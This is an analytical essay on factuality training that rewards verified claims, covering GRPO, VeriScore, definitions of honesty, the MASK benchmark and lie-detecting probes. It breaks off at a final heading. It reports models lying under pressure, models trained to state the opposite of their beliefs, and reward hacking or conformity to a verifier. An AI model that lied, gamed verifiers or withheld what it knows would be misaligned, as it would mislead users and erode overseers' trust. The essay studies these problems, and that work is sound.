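# Whether rewarding verified claims trains a model to be honest or to agree with the verifier

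## How a claim verifier turns an answer into a reward

Language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Researchers usually call the false ones hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train a finished model further, with a reward for factual accuracy. This training involves far more answers than people could check by hand, so an automatic claim verifier checks them. It retrieves documents, usually web pages, and judges whether the statements in an answer agree with them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

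*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a full training recipe that scores each statement in an answer separately. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives one that judges the whole answer at once. In both recipes, the reward depends on the wording of the answer and the retrieved documents, not on whether the model believes its statements. A rising score therefore does not show whether the model has become more honest, in the sense of stating what it believes, or only better at agreeing with the verifier.

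### Learning from scored answers

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. A program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so asking the same question eight times usually produces eight different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it samples answers, rates each with a number called a reward, and adjusts the model so that the better-rated answers become more probable. The model learns from its own attempts and their rewards, without being given a correct answer to copy.

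Both teams use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for training on mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the average reward of the group becomes the yardstick for each of them. Suppose that two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the two good answers stand at +0.75 and the six bad ones at −0.25. These differences, called advantages, determine how far and in which direction training pushes the probability of each answer. (Shao and colleagues also divide them by the standard deviation of the group. Tong Chen and colleagues keep this step and Xilun Chen and colleagues drop it.)

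If all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question, whether the answers were all good or all bad. The advantage also applies equally to every word of an answer, so a false date in a high-scoring biography is reinforced as much as the true statements around it. Biographies with false dates tend to score worse than those without them, but this difference shows up only over many answers.

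Most versions of the method penalise the model for drifting from where it started. The training program maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting model. This divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities drift apart. A larger β makes the penalty for drifting stronger. The penalty is useful because the reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and a model trained hard enough on it will find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a guard against reward hacking and notes that some recent training runs leave it out. Both factuality teams keep the penalty.

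### From a biography to a list of verdicts

Claim verifiers were first used to measure how factual a model's answers were. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies and broke each one into short statements of a single fact, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Human annotators cost about $4 per biography. A typical training run by Tong Chen and colleagues has 2,000 steps, with 16 questions per step and 8 answers per question, which makes about 256,000 answers to score. Human annotation at the same rate would cost roughly a million dollars.

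*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the idea from biographies to long answers of many kinds. Xilun Chen and colleagues turned its verifier, VeriScore, into a reward. To see how VeriScore works, suppose a model, asked about an invented scientist, writes: "Ilse Marent was an Austrian hydrologist, born in 1921, who mapped the groundwater under Graz. She joined the city's water board in 1952. She was a wonderful teacher. Late in life she taught herself Hungarian."

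The first step is claim extraction. A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences as context, and writes out every checkable claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "She joined" becomes "Ilse Marent joined". Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model leaves out opinions, advice and fiction, so the remark about her teaching doesn't affect the score.

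The program then uses each claim as a separate Google query and keeps at most ten results. For each result, it stores the title, the link and the snippet that Google displays, but not the linked page. A language model compares the claim with these results and returns one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the results back every part of it and none conflicts with any part. It is contradicted if at least one part conflicts with some result. The third verdict is no evidence, which Song and colleagues call "inconclusive". It applies when the results neither confirm nor refute some part of the claim, and in the rarer cases when the results conflict with each other.

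| Claim extracted from the answer | Search results | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marent was an Austrian hydrologist | An encyclopedia entry with the same description | Supported |
| Ilse Marent was born in 1921 | The same entry, with the same year | Supported |
| Ilse Marent mapped the groundwater under Graz | A history of the city's water supply | Supported |
| Ilse Marent joined the Graz water board in 1952 | Two pages with the year 1955 | Contradicted |
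| Ilse Marent taught herself Hungarian late in life | Pages about her work, none about languages | No evidence |

In real answers, inconclusive claims are far more common than contradicted ones. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims from model answers against search results. The annotators found 176 supported (55 percent) and only 9 contradicted. For 128 claims (40 percent), the results left some part unresolved, and for another 7 they conflicted. Some of the unresolved claims were too vague to check, such as one about "a systematic review" in a named journal that didn't indicate which review. For others, no result mentioned the relevant detail or tied the parts of the claim together. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". That was reasonable for measurement, but a reward based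 on this category penalizes a claim the web never mentions as much as one it refutes.

A verdict of "supported" is also weaker than "true". Min and colleagues say their score measures agreement with a chosen source, not a single global truth. When they examined thirty unsupported claims from the search-assisted system PerplexityAI, they had to judge seven by what the source did not mention. For example, the system had listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Wikipedia's page on her does not mention the film, and its page on the film does not mention her. The annotators counted the claim as an error because they reasoned that Wikipedia would have mentioned it if it were true. Another of the thirty claims traced back to an inaccurate sentence in Wikipedia. Later verifiers use stronger models and wider searches but follow the same basic procedure. *Only Say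 What You Know* (2026) uses the same sequence of extraction, retrieval and verification, with GPT-5 as the judge.

### Two formulas

A list of verdicts is not yet a reward, because reinforcement learning needs one number per answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues compute it as

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims extracted from it. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The experimenters choose the weights λ and μ. The model has to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. An output that breaks this format gets a reward of −1, whatever it contains. The verifier checks only the answer.

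The first term is the share of claims that the documents support. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also lowers the score of short answers, so a single supported claim scores 1/2, while ten score 10/11 and fifty score 50/51. Even so, a model can most easily get a high share by writing very little, since one safe fact is much easier to get right than fifty. The second term rewards the number of supported claims, with a logarithm so that each further claim adds less than the one before.

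The third term, W, guards against accurate answers to the wrong question. A model that recited the same correct Wikipedia article in reply to everything would score very well on the other two terms. In an early experiment, the model did something similar when asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To compute W, the starting model writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the trained model's answer is better. It is instructed not to verify any facts, so accuracy enters the reward only through F and T.

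In their main model the team set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so in practice the reward is the share of supported claims plus a bonus of 0.1 for a helpful answer. The biography of Marent has three supported claims out of five. Its reward is 3/6, or 0.5, and 0.6 if it also wins the comparison. If the model had written 1955 for the water board, these rewards would have been 0.67 and 0.77.

The reward of Tong Chen and colleagues is much simpler:

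r = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and r = 0 otherwise

Here, a language model receives the question, the complete answer and eight retrieved passages, and looks for conflicts without first extracting claims. The passages come from a fixed store built before training. For each question, the team collected up to ten web pages, using a reference response to that question as the search query, and discarded questions for which they found fewer than three. During training, a retriever picks the passages in the store closest to the model's answer. The team acknowledge that the store may lack some relevant information. If an answer makes a claim about an aspect of the subject that the reference response didn't cover, the retriever may well find no relevant passage.

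The text of their paper defines an answer as correct if the evidence supports everything in it. The formula is more lenient, and so are the verifier's instructions, which allow information missing from the passages as long as nothing there conflicts with it. However, there is no partial credit. The biography of Marent earns 0 because the year 1952 is wrong, and it would still earn 0 if it also contained thirty correct claims. With 1955 instead, it earns 1. The sentence about Hungarian lowers the reward under the first formula, because it adds to T but not to F, and doesn't affect the reward under the second.

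### Three lessons a model could learn

Every quantity in these two formulas is computed from the text of the question, the answer, the documents and a reference answer, and none refers to what the model believes. If two models produce the same biography word for word, they earn the same reward, even if one remembered every date and the other guessed them correctly by luck. The KL penalty does not correct this. It keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which no doubt reflects its beliefs to some extent, but it penalizes giving up a bad habit of guessing just as it penalizes giving up a good habit of candour.

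The reward can still affect honesty indirectly, because a model's beliefs help shape what it writes, and training strengthens whatever tends to produce answers that score well. At least three habits would do that, and the claims about Marent can illustrate each one if we make some assumptions about what the model knows.

One habit the model could learn is to state what it believes and leave out its guesses. Suppose it believes Marent was born in 1921 but sometimes writes 1923 because sampling is random. The documents give 1921, so answers with that year get a higher reward than the others in their group. Many cases like this could teach the model the habit, which is the outcome we would want from training for factuality.

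A model could instead learn to say what the verifier will accept. Suppose Marent joined the water board in 1952 and the model learned this from the board's own annual report, but the popular web pages all copy a misprint giving 1955, so the verifier credits 1955. A model that learns to write 1955 while still taking 1952 to be right has learned conformity, and it earns more reward for a wrong answer than for the correct one.

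The model could instead learn to say only what can be looked up. Suppose the sentence about Hungarian is true, and the model knows it from a colleague's memoir that no search engine reaches. Under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, the model can raise its score by leaving the sentence out. The remaining answer would contain nothing the model disbelieves, but the model would be withholding something it knows from the reader.

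Xilun Chen and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They list as a limitation the risk that training against one verification system will fit the model to that system's quirks. To reduce this risk, they use different language models as verifiers in training and in the final evaluation, which should expose a model that has only learned to satisfy one verifier. This helps much less with the misprint, because both verifiers get their evidence from Google and would find the same wrong year there.

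For a well-documented fact such as the year of birth, all three habits produce the same sentence, so a high factuality score doesn't show which one the model has learned. The habits produce different answers only where the model's belief differs from what the documents contain, or where the documents contain nothing on the matter. The same model could also learn all three, with candour about famous people, conformity where the web repeats an error, and silence about whatever it read in a memoir.

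## Belief, truthfulness and honesty

To tell candour, conformity and withholding apart, researchers need a definition of honesty that separates it from accuracy, and a way to find out what a model believes. Both are difficult, and some critics doubt that language models believe anything.

### Three properties of a speaker

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish three properties of an AI system that makes statements. The system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. For every statement S:

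- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

The last two lines together imply the first, so an honest system without false beliefs states only truths. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this, because an honest system can state any number of falsehoods as long as it believes them. Truthfulness doesn't strictly imply honesty either, but Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because it is hard to state only truths without keeping track of what is true.

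Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the same ideas for a single answer to a question about some unknown quantity Y, such as the year in which someone took a job. The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

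where both probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues go on to prove when best guesses and true answers coincide.

When the agent is unsure, an answer can meet one definition of honesty but not the other. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.40 to Ilse Marent, the invented hydrologist, having joined the Graz water board in 1952, 0.35 to 1955 and 0.25 to 1950. "1952" is then its honest answer by the definition of Friedl and colleagues, although the model gives this answer a 0.60 probability of being wrong. The definition of Evans and colleagues requires the model to *believe* that she joined in 1952, and it is doubtful that it does. The best-guess definition suits a quiz, where the model has to name a year. The stricter definition fits a biography better, because the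 model can choose what to include and a reader will take a flat statement as more than a guess.

Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness as well as honesty. Checking whether a statement is true doesn't require deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry about "strategic delusion", in which a system that must be honest but gains from stating a falsehood could come to believe it, and so state it honestly. Rewarding claims that pass a verifier is close to their proposal, except that the verifier checks agreement with documents as a proxy for truth.

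### Eight cases

A claim can be true or false, the model can believe or disbelieve it, and the verifier can accept or reject it, which makes eight combinations. Honesty and reward conflict when the model would lose reward by stating something it believes, or gain reward by stating something it disbelieves.

| True? | Believed? | Accepted? | Claim about Marent | Honesty and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
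| Yes | Yes | Yes | She was born in 1921. The model and the web agree. | No conflict |
| Yes | Yes | No | She joined the water board in 1952. The model learned this from the board's annual report, but the web pages copy a misprint giving 1955. | **Conflict** |
| Yes | No | Yes | She mapped the groundwater under Graz. The model thinks it was Linz, and the web correctly has Graz. | **Conflict** |
| Yes | No | No | She had a sister. The model and an encyclopedia both have her as an only child. | No conflict |
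| No | Yes | Yes | She died in 1990. She died in 1991, but the model and the encyclopedia share the error. | No conflict |
| No | Yes | No | She studied in Vienna. The model believes it, and the web correctly has Zurich. | **Conflict** |
| No | No | Yes | She joined the water board in 1955. The model knows better, but the web pages carry the misprint. | **Conflict** |
| No | No | No | She won the 1960 Nobel Prize in Physics. The list of laureates has someone else. | No conflict |

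Whether there is a conflict depends only on whether the model and the verifier disagree, but whether the conflict is bad depends on which of them is right. The verifier is right about Graz and Vienna, so the reward pushes the model towards the truth, and the model could end the conflict by correcting its belief. The verifier is wrong about the water board, so the reward favours a claim that the model had correctly recognised as false. The model believes both "Graz" and "1955" to be false and gets credit for both, and the score doesn't show that the first is a correction and the second a misprint.

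In each of the rejected examples, some document contradicts the claim. When no document mentions the matter, as with Marent's Hungarian, honesty and reward conflict under Xilun Chen and colleagues' formula but not under Tong Chen and colleagues' formula. The table also assumes that the model has a definite view on everything, but often it doesn't. A model may make up a date without believing or disbelieving it. Stating that date as fact is still dishonest by Evans and colleagues' definition, because the model doesn't believe it.

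### Estimating what a model believes

Anyone with good enough sources can fill in the first column of the table, and running the verifier fills in the third. Filling in the belief column requires some access to the model, and the simplest kind is asking it what it believes.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. The model receives a human-written pressure prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request to draft a press statement that would read better with a different figure. Separately, the testers ask the model a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat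 them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.

A second language model then reads each response and extracts the value it commits to, and a program compares the extracted values. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do replies where the model has no consistent belief. Accuracy is scored separately by comparing the belief with the known answer, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that doesn't know the poverty rate from one that knows it and writes something else. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. After GPT-4o had given its answers, they also asked it, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent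 of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

The MASK Benchmark (2025) mainly found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 percent and Grok 2 on 63.0 percent. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies.

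Scores from 2026 are much higher, at least for one developer. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives Anthropic's own MASK figures as 91.7 percent honest for Opus 4.7, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 95.4 percent for the older Opus 4.5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also gives 95.4 percent for that model. Developers differ widely, though. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post about events in 2025, cites a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, above the company's own threshold of 50 percent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest reduces its rate of lying. These results fit the view of Ren and colleagues that honesty scores depend on design decisions and later training, not just size. Still, developers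 run the test on their own models, and 1,000 of the examples are public, so part of the improvement could be specific to the test.

A more serious limitation of MASK for studying verifier rewards is that it detects only a gap between what a model writes under pressure and what it answers without pressure. A model that had learned from a verifier to write "1955" in every context would show no gap, and MASK would record 1955 as its belief.

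The probabilities behind a model's answers give a finer estimate of its credence. A researcher can ask whether Marent joined the board in 1952 and read off the probability, say 0.7, that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. This can reveal doubt that a single sampled answer hides. But the probability also shifts with the wording of the question, and training that changes the model's answers changes it directly. Economists get around unreliable reports from people by paying forecasters under a scoring rule, which lets them maximise their expected earnings by reporting their real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment, and that nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could.

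Probes use a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a sentence, instead of its answers. Researchers collect the activations for many statements they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, it may have identified how the model represents truth.

A probe that seems to detect truth in a model's internal state may be detecting something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, rebuilt an earlier probe for the model LLaMA 30b. It did well on plain statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", even on subjects missing from its training data. They then tested six versions of the probe on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five did worse than chance. Adding some negated statements to the training data helped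 surprisingly little. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which looks for a probability-like quantity whose values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, with neither near one half. The resulting probes met this condition almost perfectly but identified true statements only 50 to 57 percent of the time, and some only detected which sentence contained the negation.

More varied training data can fix the problem with negation, but researchers can still only label statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein note that, for such statements, being true coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or being "true and easily verifiable online". A probe could learn any of these instead of truth and score equally well. If it learned "widely believed", it could indicate that the model believes the misprint about 1955. If it learned "true and easily verifiable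 online", it could indicate that the model disbelieves the sentence about Hungarian. In both cases, the probe's output would match the verifier's verdict when researchers need an independent reading of the model's belief.

### Whether there is a belief to find

Perhaps probes fail because the model has no beliefs for them to find. Murray Shanahan, whose argument Levinstein and Herrmann discuss, holds that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts which words come next. Such a system could produce the sentence "Marent was born in 1921" without having any belief about when she was born, and it would then make no sense to ask whether the system was honest.

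Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about companies to earn them. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet they track the truth about many things. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. This reply shows only that a word predictor could have beliefs. Whether any actual model has them is, in their view, largely an empirical question.

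Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for testing whether something inside a model counts as a belief. Accuracy requires that the beliefs read off from the model are mostly true on questions it should be able to answer. Coherence requires that a model that accepts a sentence also accepts its paraphrases and rejects its negation. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. All four criteria come in degrees. The probes that failed on negation show why accuracy alone isn't enough.

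Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test the four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing a model's activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed its later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found a direction for truth that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results are a partial answer to the sceptics, since a representation that guides output is more than a pattern that happens to correlate with truth.

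In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to state the opposite of what they believe, and confirmed their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning. He tested four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models that were prompted to lie. On the ordinary models, all four detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had favoured models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. This is a problem for studying verifier rewards, because a model that had learned to agree with the verifier would also have learned it through training, so the detectors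 may fail on it too.

Another approach defines belief by behaviour rather than inner representations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for whom a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. MASK uses much the same idea. This definition makes belief easy to test, but it needs a standard for what counts as consistent. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, observes that any behaviour makes sense if one attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. He would therefore measure models against the beliefs that a rational agent ought to form in their circumstances. Evans and colleagues combine the two approaches, expecting a good method to attribute beliefs that both predict what a system does where it is competent and correspond to the computations behind its behaviour.

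No current method meets that standard with much certainty, but studying a training reward doesn't require a full theory of mind. For that purpose, it is enough to define a model's belief as what it treats as true across varied neutral questions. Its answers, answer probabilities and activations are fallible evidence of that belief. Researchers also need to specify when the model held the belief. If a model answers "1952" to every neutral question about a fact before training and "1955" afterwards, training may have changed its belief or only its answers.

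### Hard cases

Friedl and colleagues illustrate sincere error with a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time. When they report an offside that didn't happen, he calls it. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, ignores their accurate report and gets the call wrong. He is also honest, but he had the information he needed. Penalizing wrong calls could teach the suspicious referee to trust his linesmen, but the first referee already trusts his and would learn nothing useful from it.

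A statement can also be truthful but dishonest. Suppose the model thinks Marent worked in Linz, writes "Graz" to mislead the reader, and turns out to be right. Researchers disagree about whether this is a lie. Ren and colleagues would call it one because it contradicts the model's belief and is meant to deceive. xAI would not, because it defines lying as knowingly making false statements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) would also exclude it, because it defines a lie as a wrong answer that a model gives when instructed to deceive and would otherwise get right. Evans and colleagues also require a lie to be false, though they don't require the system to disbelieve it. The verifier would credit the claim because it matches the documents.

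Role-play is harder to classify. A model asked to play Charles Darwin may say that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, a respectable theory in his day. Under the formula for honesty, taken literally, this is dishonest because the model states something it doesn't believe. But Evans and colleagues' verbal definition requires an honest system to avoid *asserting* what it doesn't believe, and an actor doesn't assert his lines. For Ren and colleagues, dishonesty likewise requires an intent to make the listener believe the statement, and they kept obvious fiction out of their prompts. A verifier that receives only the sentence about the aether, without the role-play request, would mark it as contradicted.

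Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such roles change what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used probes to score falsehoods that each figure would have believed. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representations. After light training on answers written in character, the falsehoods' scores rose by only 0.05, and the model defended the falsehoods against a challenge just 14 percent of the time. After a more thorough kind of character training, the scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the falsehoods 62 percent of the time. With this training, it is no longer obvious that the model is only playing a part. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that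 the probes could be tracking something other than belief, but the change in how the model responds to a challenge doesn't depend on the probes.

Hedged statements need a different definition of honesty, because they report a degree of belief. Friedl and colleagues note that someone asking about an uncertain quantity may want the best guess, the credences or the expected value. In the earlier example, the model has credences of 0.40 for 1952, 0.35 for 1955 and 0.25 for 1950, so its best guess is 1952. The expected value is about 1952.6, which rounds to 1953, a year the model rules out. A biographer would do better to write "in the early 1950s, possibly 1952", which conveys the model's doubt fairly well. "Almost certainly in 1952" would overstate its confidence and so would be dishonest, even if 1952 is correct. MASK treats non-committal wording as taking no position, so it doesn't distinguish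 a fair hedge from an evasive one.

Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never states anything perfectly satisfies the definitions of truthful and honest. The MASK honesty score has a milder form of this weakness. It is the share of examples without a lie, so evading a question instead of lying raises it. In the 2025 results, no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 percent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent, so it must have evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27 percent. Withholding a belief makes a system less useful, whether or not it is ever dishonest. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems whose statements are likely to be true and which are also likely to state the truth when asked. Rewarding the share of supported claims in an answer serves the first aim to the extent that the documents are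 correct, but it does not serve the second.

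## When paying for true claims also pays for honest ones

Nobody can yet read a model's beliefs reliably enough to reward it for stating them. A developer who wants an honest model can instead reward true statements and leave the model to use its beliefs to find them. Under some conditions this works, even if the verifier makes a fair number of mistakes.

### Why check truth and not belief

Evans and colleagues want a standard that outsiders can enforce, and an outsider can check whether a statement is true without looking inside the system that made it. A rule that required only honesty would be easy to evade, because a developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one so hard to interpret that nobody could establish what it believed. Training could also make systems this hard to interpret, without anyone intending it, if systems that lie freely earn more reward than systems that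 can't.

It can also be unclear whose beliefs determine whether a statement is honest. Evans and colleagues imagine a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although she hasn't. A network of AI systems could likewise produce falsehoods even if no part of it stated anything it disbelieved. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built the network could still be responsible if the network as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

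Evans and colleagues propose a narrower standard than "never say anything false", because nobody knows everything that is true. Their standard forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A system may nearly always stay silent instead. They see certifying honesty as a possible addition to this standard.

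A model that repeats an error from a generally reliable source loses as much reward as one that guessed wrong, even if it couldn't have foreseen the error. This matters less in training than it would in judging a single answer, because training depends on the average reward, and over thousands of answers well-founded claims pass more often than guesses.

### How acceptance follows credence

Suppose a verifier accepts true claims with probability s and false claims with probability f, and a model gives some claim a credence of p. From the model's point of view, there are two ways for the claim to pass. It could be true and accepted, with probability sp, or false and accepted, with probability f(1 − p). The acceptance probability a is the sum:

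a = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

A claim's chance of passing goes in a straight line from f, when the model is sure the claim is false, to s, when it is sure the claim is true. If s is greater than f, and both are the same for every claim, the claims the model believes more strongly are also more likely to pass.

In the earlier example, the model gives credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to Ilse Marent having joined the Graz water board in 1952, 1955 and 1950. With a verifier that has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the acceptance probabilities for those years are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.30. The verifier's mistakes bring the three numbers closer together but don't change their order. If the model has to name a year, it is most likely to be accepted if it names 1952, which is its honest best guess.

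*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same linear relationship for training on mathematics problems. It treats the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the correct verdict, and shows that the expected reward is (s − f) times the correct reward, plus f. Friedl and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a football referee. If an infallible video review checks every decision he makes, and he is rewarded for each correct one, his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely. They add that if the evaluator's mistakes are random, the agent may still have an incentive to be honest.

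However, the credence p is the model's own estimate, while the reward depends on how often its claims are true. With the verifier above, claims the model holds at 0.8 will pass 74 percent of the time if 80 percent of them are true. If only half are true, they will pass 50 percent of the time, and training will reward them at that lower rate. The argument therefore assumes that the model's credences are reasonably calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the claims it holds at 0.8 are true. The ranking alone requires only that claims held with greater confidence are true more often.

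### Noise slows the training down

A model in training doesn't work out acceptance probabilities, and its answers change only as GRPO reinforces some of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what this process does when the verifier makes random mistakes. Let w be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. Under GRPO, they find that w changes over time at the rate

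dw/dt = −η · (s − f)/σ · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from s − f, every quantity here is positive while the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes wrongly, so the sign of s − f decides the direction. When s is greater than f, wrong answers die out. When the two are equal, the reward teaches the model nothing, and when f is greater, wrong answers take over.

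The size of s − f affects only how fast the model learns. At 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier, but it reaches the same result. To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted some of the verdicts. As predicted, the model's accuracy on new problems rose when s − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

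This is encouraging for verifier rewards, since a mediocre verifier seems to be good enough with longer training. But the same analysis shows that training can only strengthen answers the model already gives occasionally. If the model never writes "1952", this reward can't teach it to. The analysis also doesn't cover models that can decline to answer, for which the verifier's random mistakes do more than slow training.

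### When a claim is worth making

Let an accepted claim earn 1 point, a rejected claim cost c points, and silence earn 0. The expected reward for making a claim is a − c(1 − a), which is greater than zero when

a > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should state a claim only if it has a better than even chance of passing. For the verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the chance of passing is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above 0.5 when p is above 0.5. The model would then leave out the year Marent joined the water board, because even 1952 has a credence of only 0.40. It should also leave the year out under the stricter definition of honesty.

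With a perfect verifier, a equals p, and the designer can set the required credence directly through the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models this rule when testing them. The instructions would ask a model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A level of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

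With an imperfect verifier, substituting the formula for a gives the required credence:

p > (c/(1 + c) − f)/(s − f)

The following table gives this value for four verifiers and three penalties.

| Verifier | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (s = 1, f = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Balanced (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.81 | Never worth it |
| Strict (s = 0.7, f = 0.1) | 0.67 | Never worth it | Never worth it |
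| Lenient (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.75 | Never worth it |

With c = 1 and a balanced verifier, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. In most other cases they move the threshold. With c = 1 and the lenient verifier, the model can expect to gain reward by stating a claim it thinks is probably false, with only a 40 percent chance of being true. With a penalty of 9, none of the three imperfect verifiers accepts true claims often enough to make any claim worth the risk, so the best policy is to say nothing. Random mistakes preserve the order of the model's beliefs, but the threshold is right only if the penalty suits the verifier.

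A designer who knows s and f can correct for this. To make the threshold 0.75 with the balanced verifier, the designer needs c/(1 + c) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, so c should be about 2.3 instead of 3. Cai and colleagues instead correct the verdict, subtracting f and dividing by s − f. With the balanced verifier, an accepted answer then counts as 1.125 and a rejected one as −0.125, so correct answers average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. To estimate how often the verifier rejects correct answers, they have a second model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. This would be less useful for claims about obscure people, because a second model that sees the same search results will probably miss the same facts.

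### Whether models learn the rule

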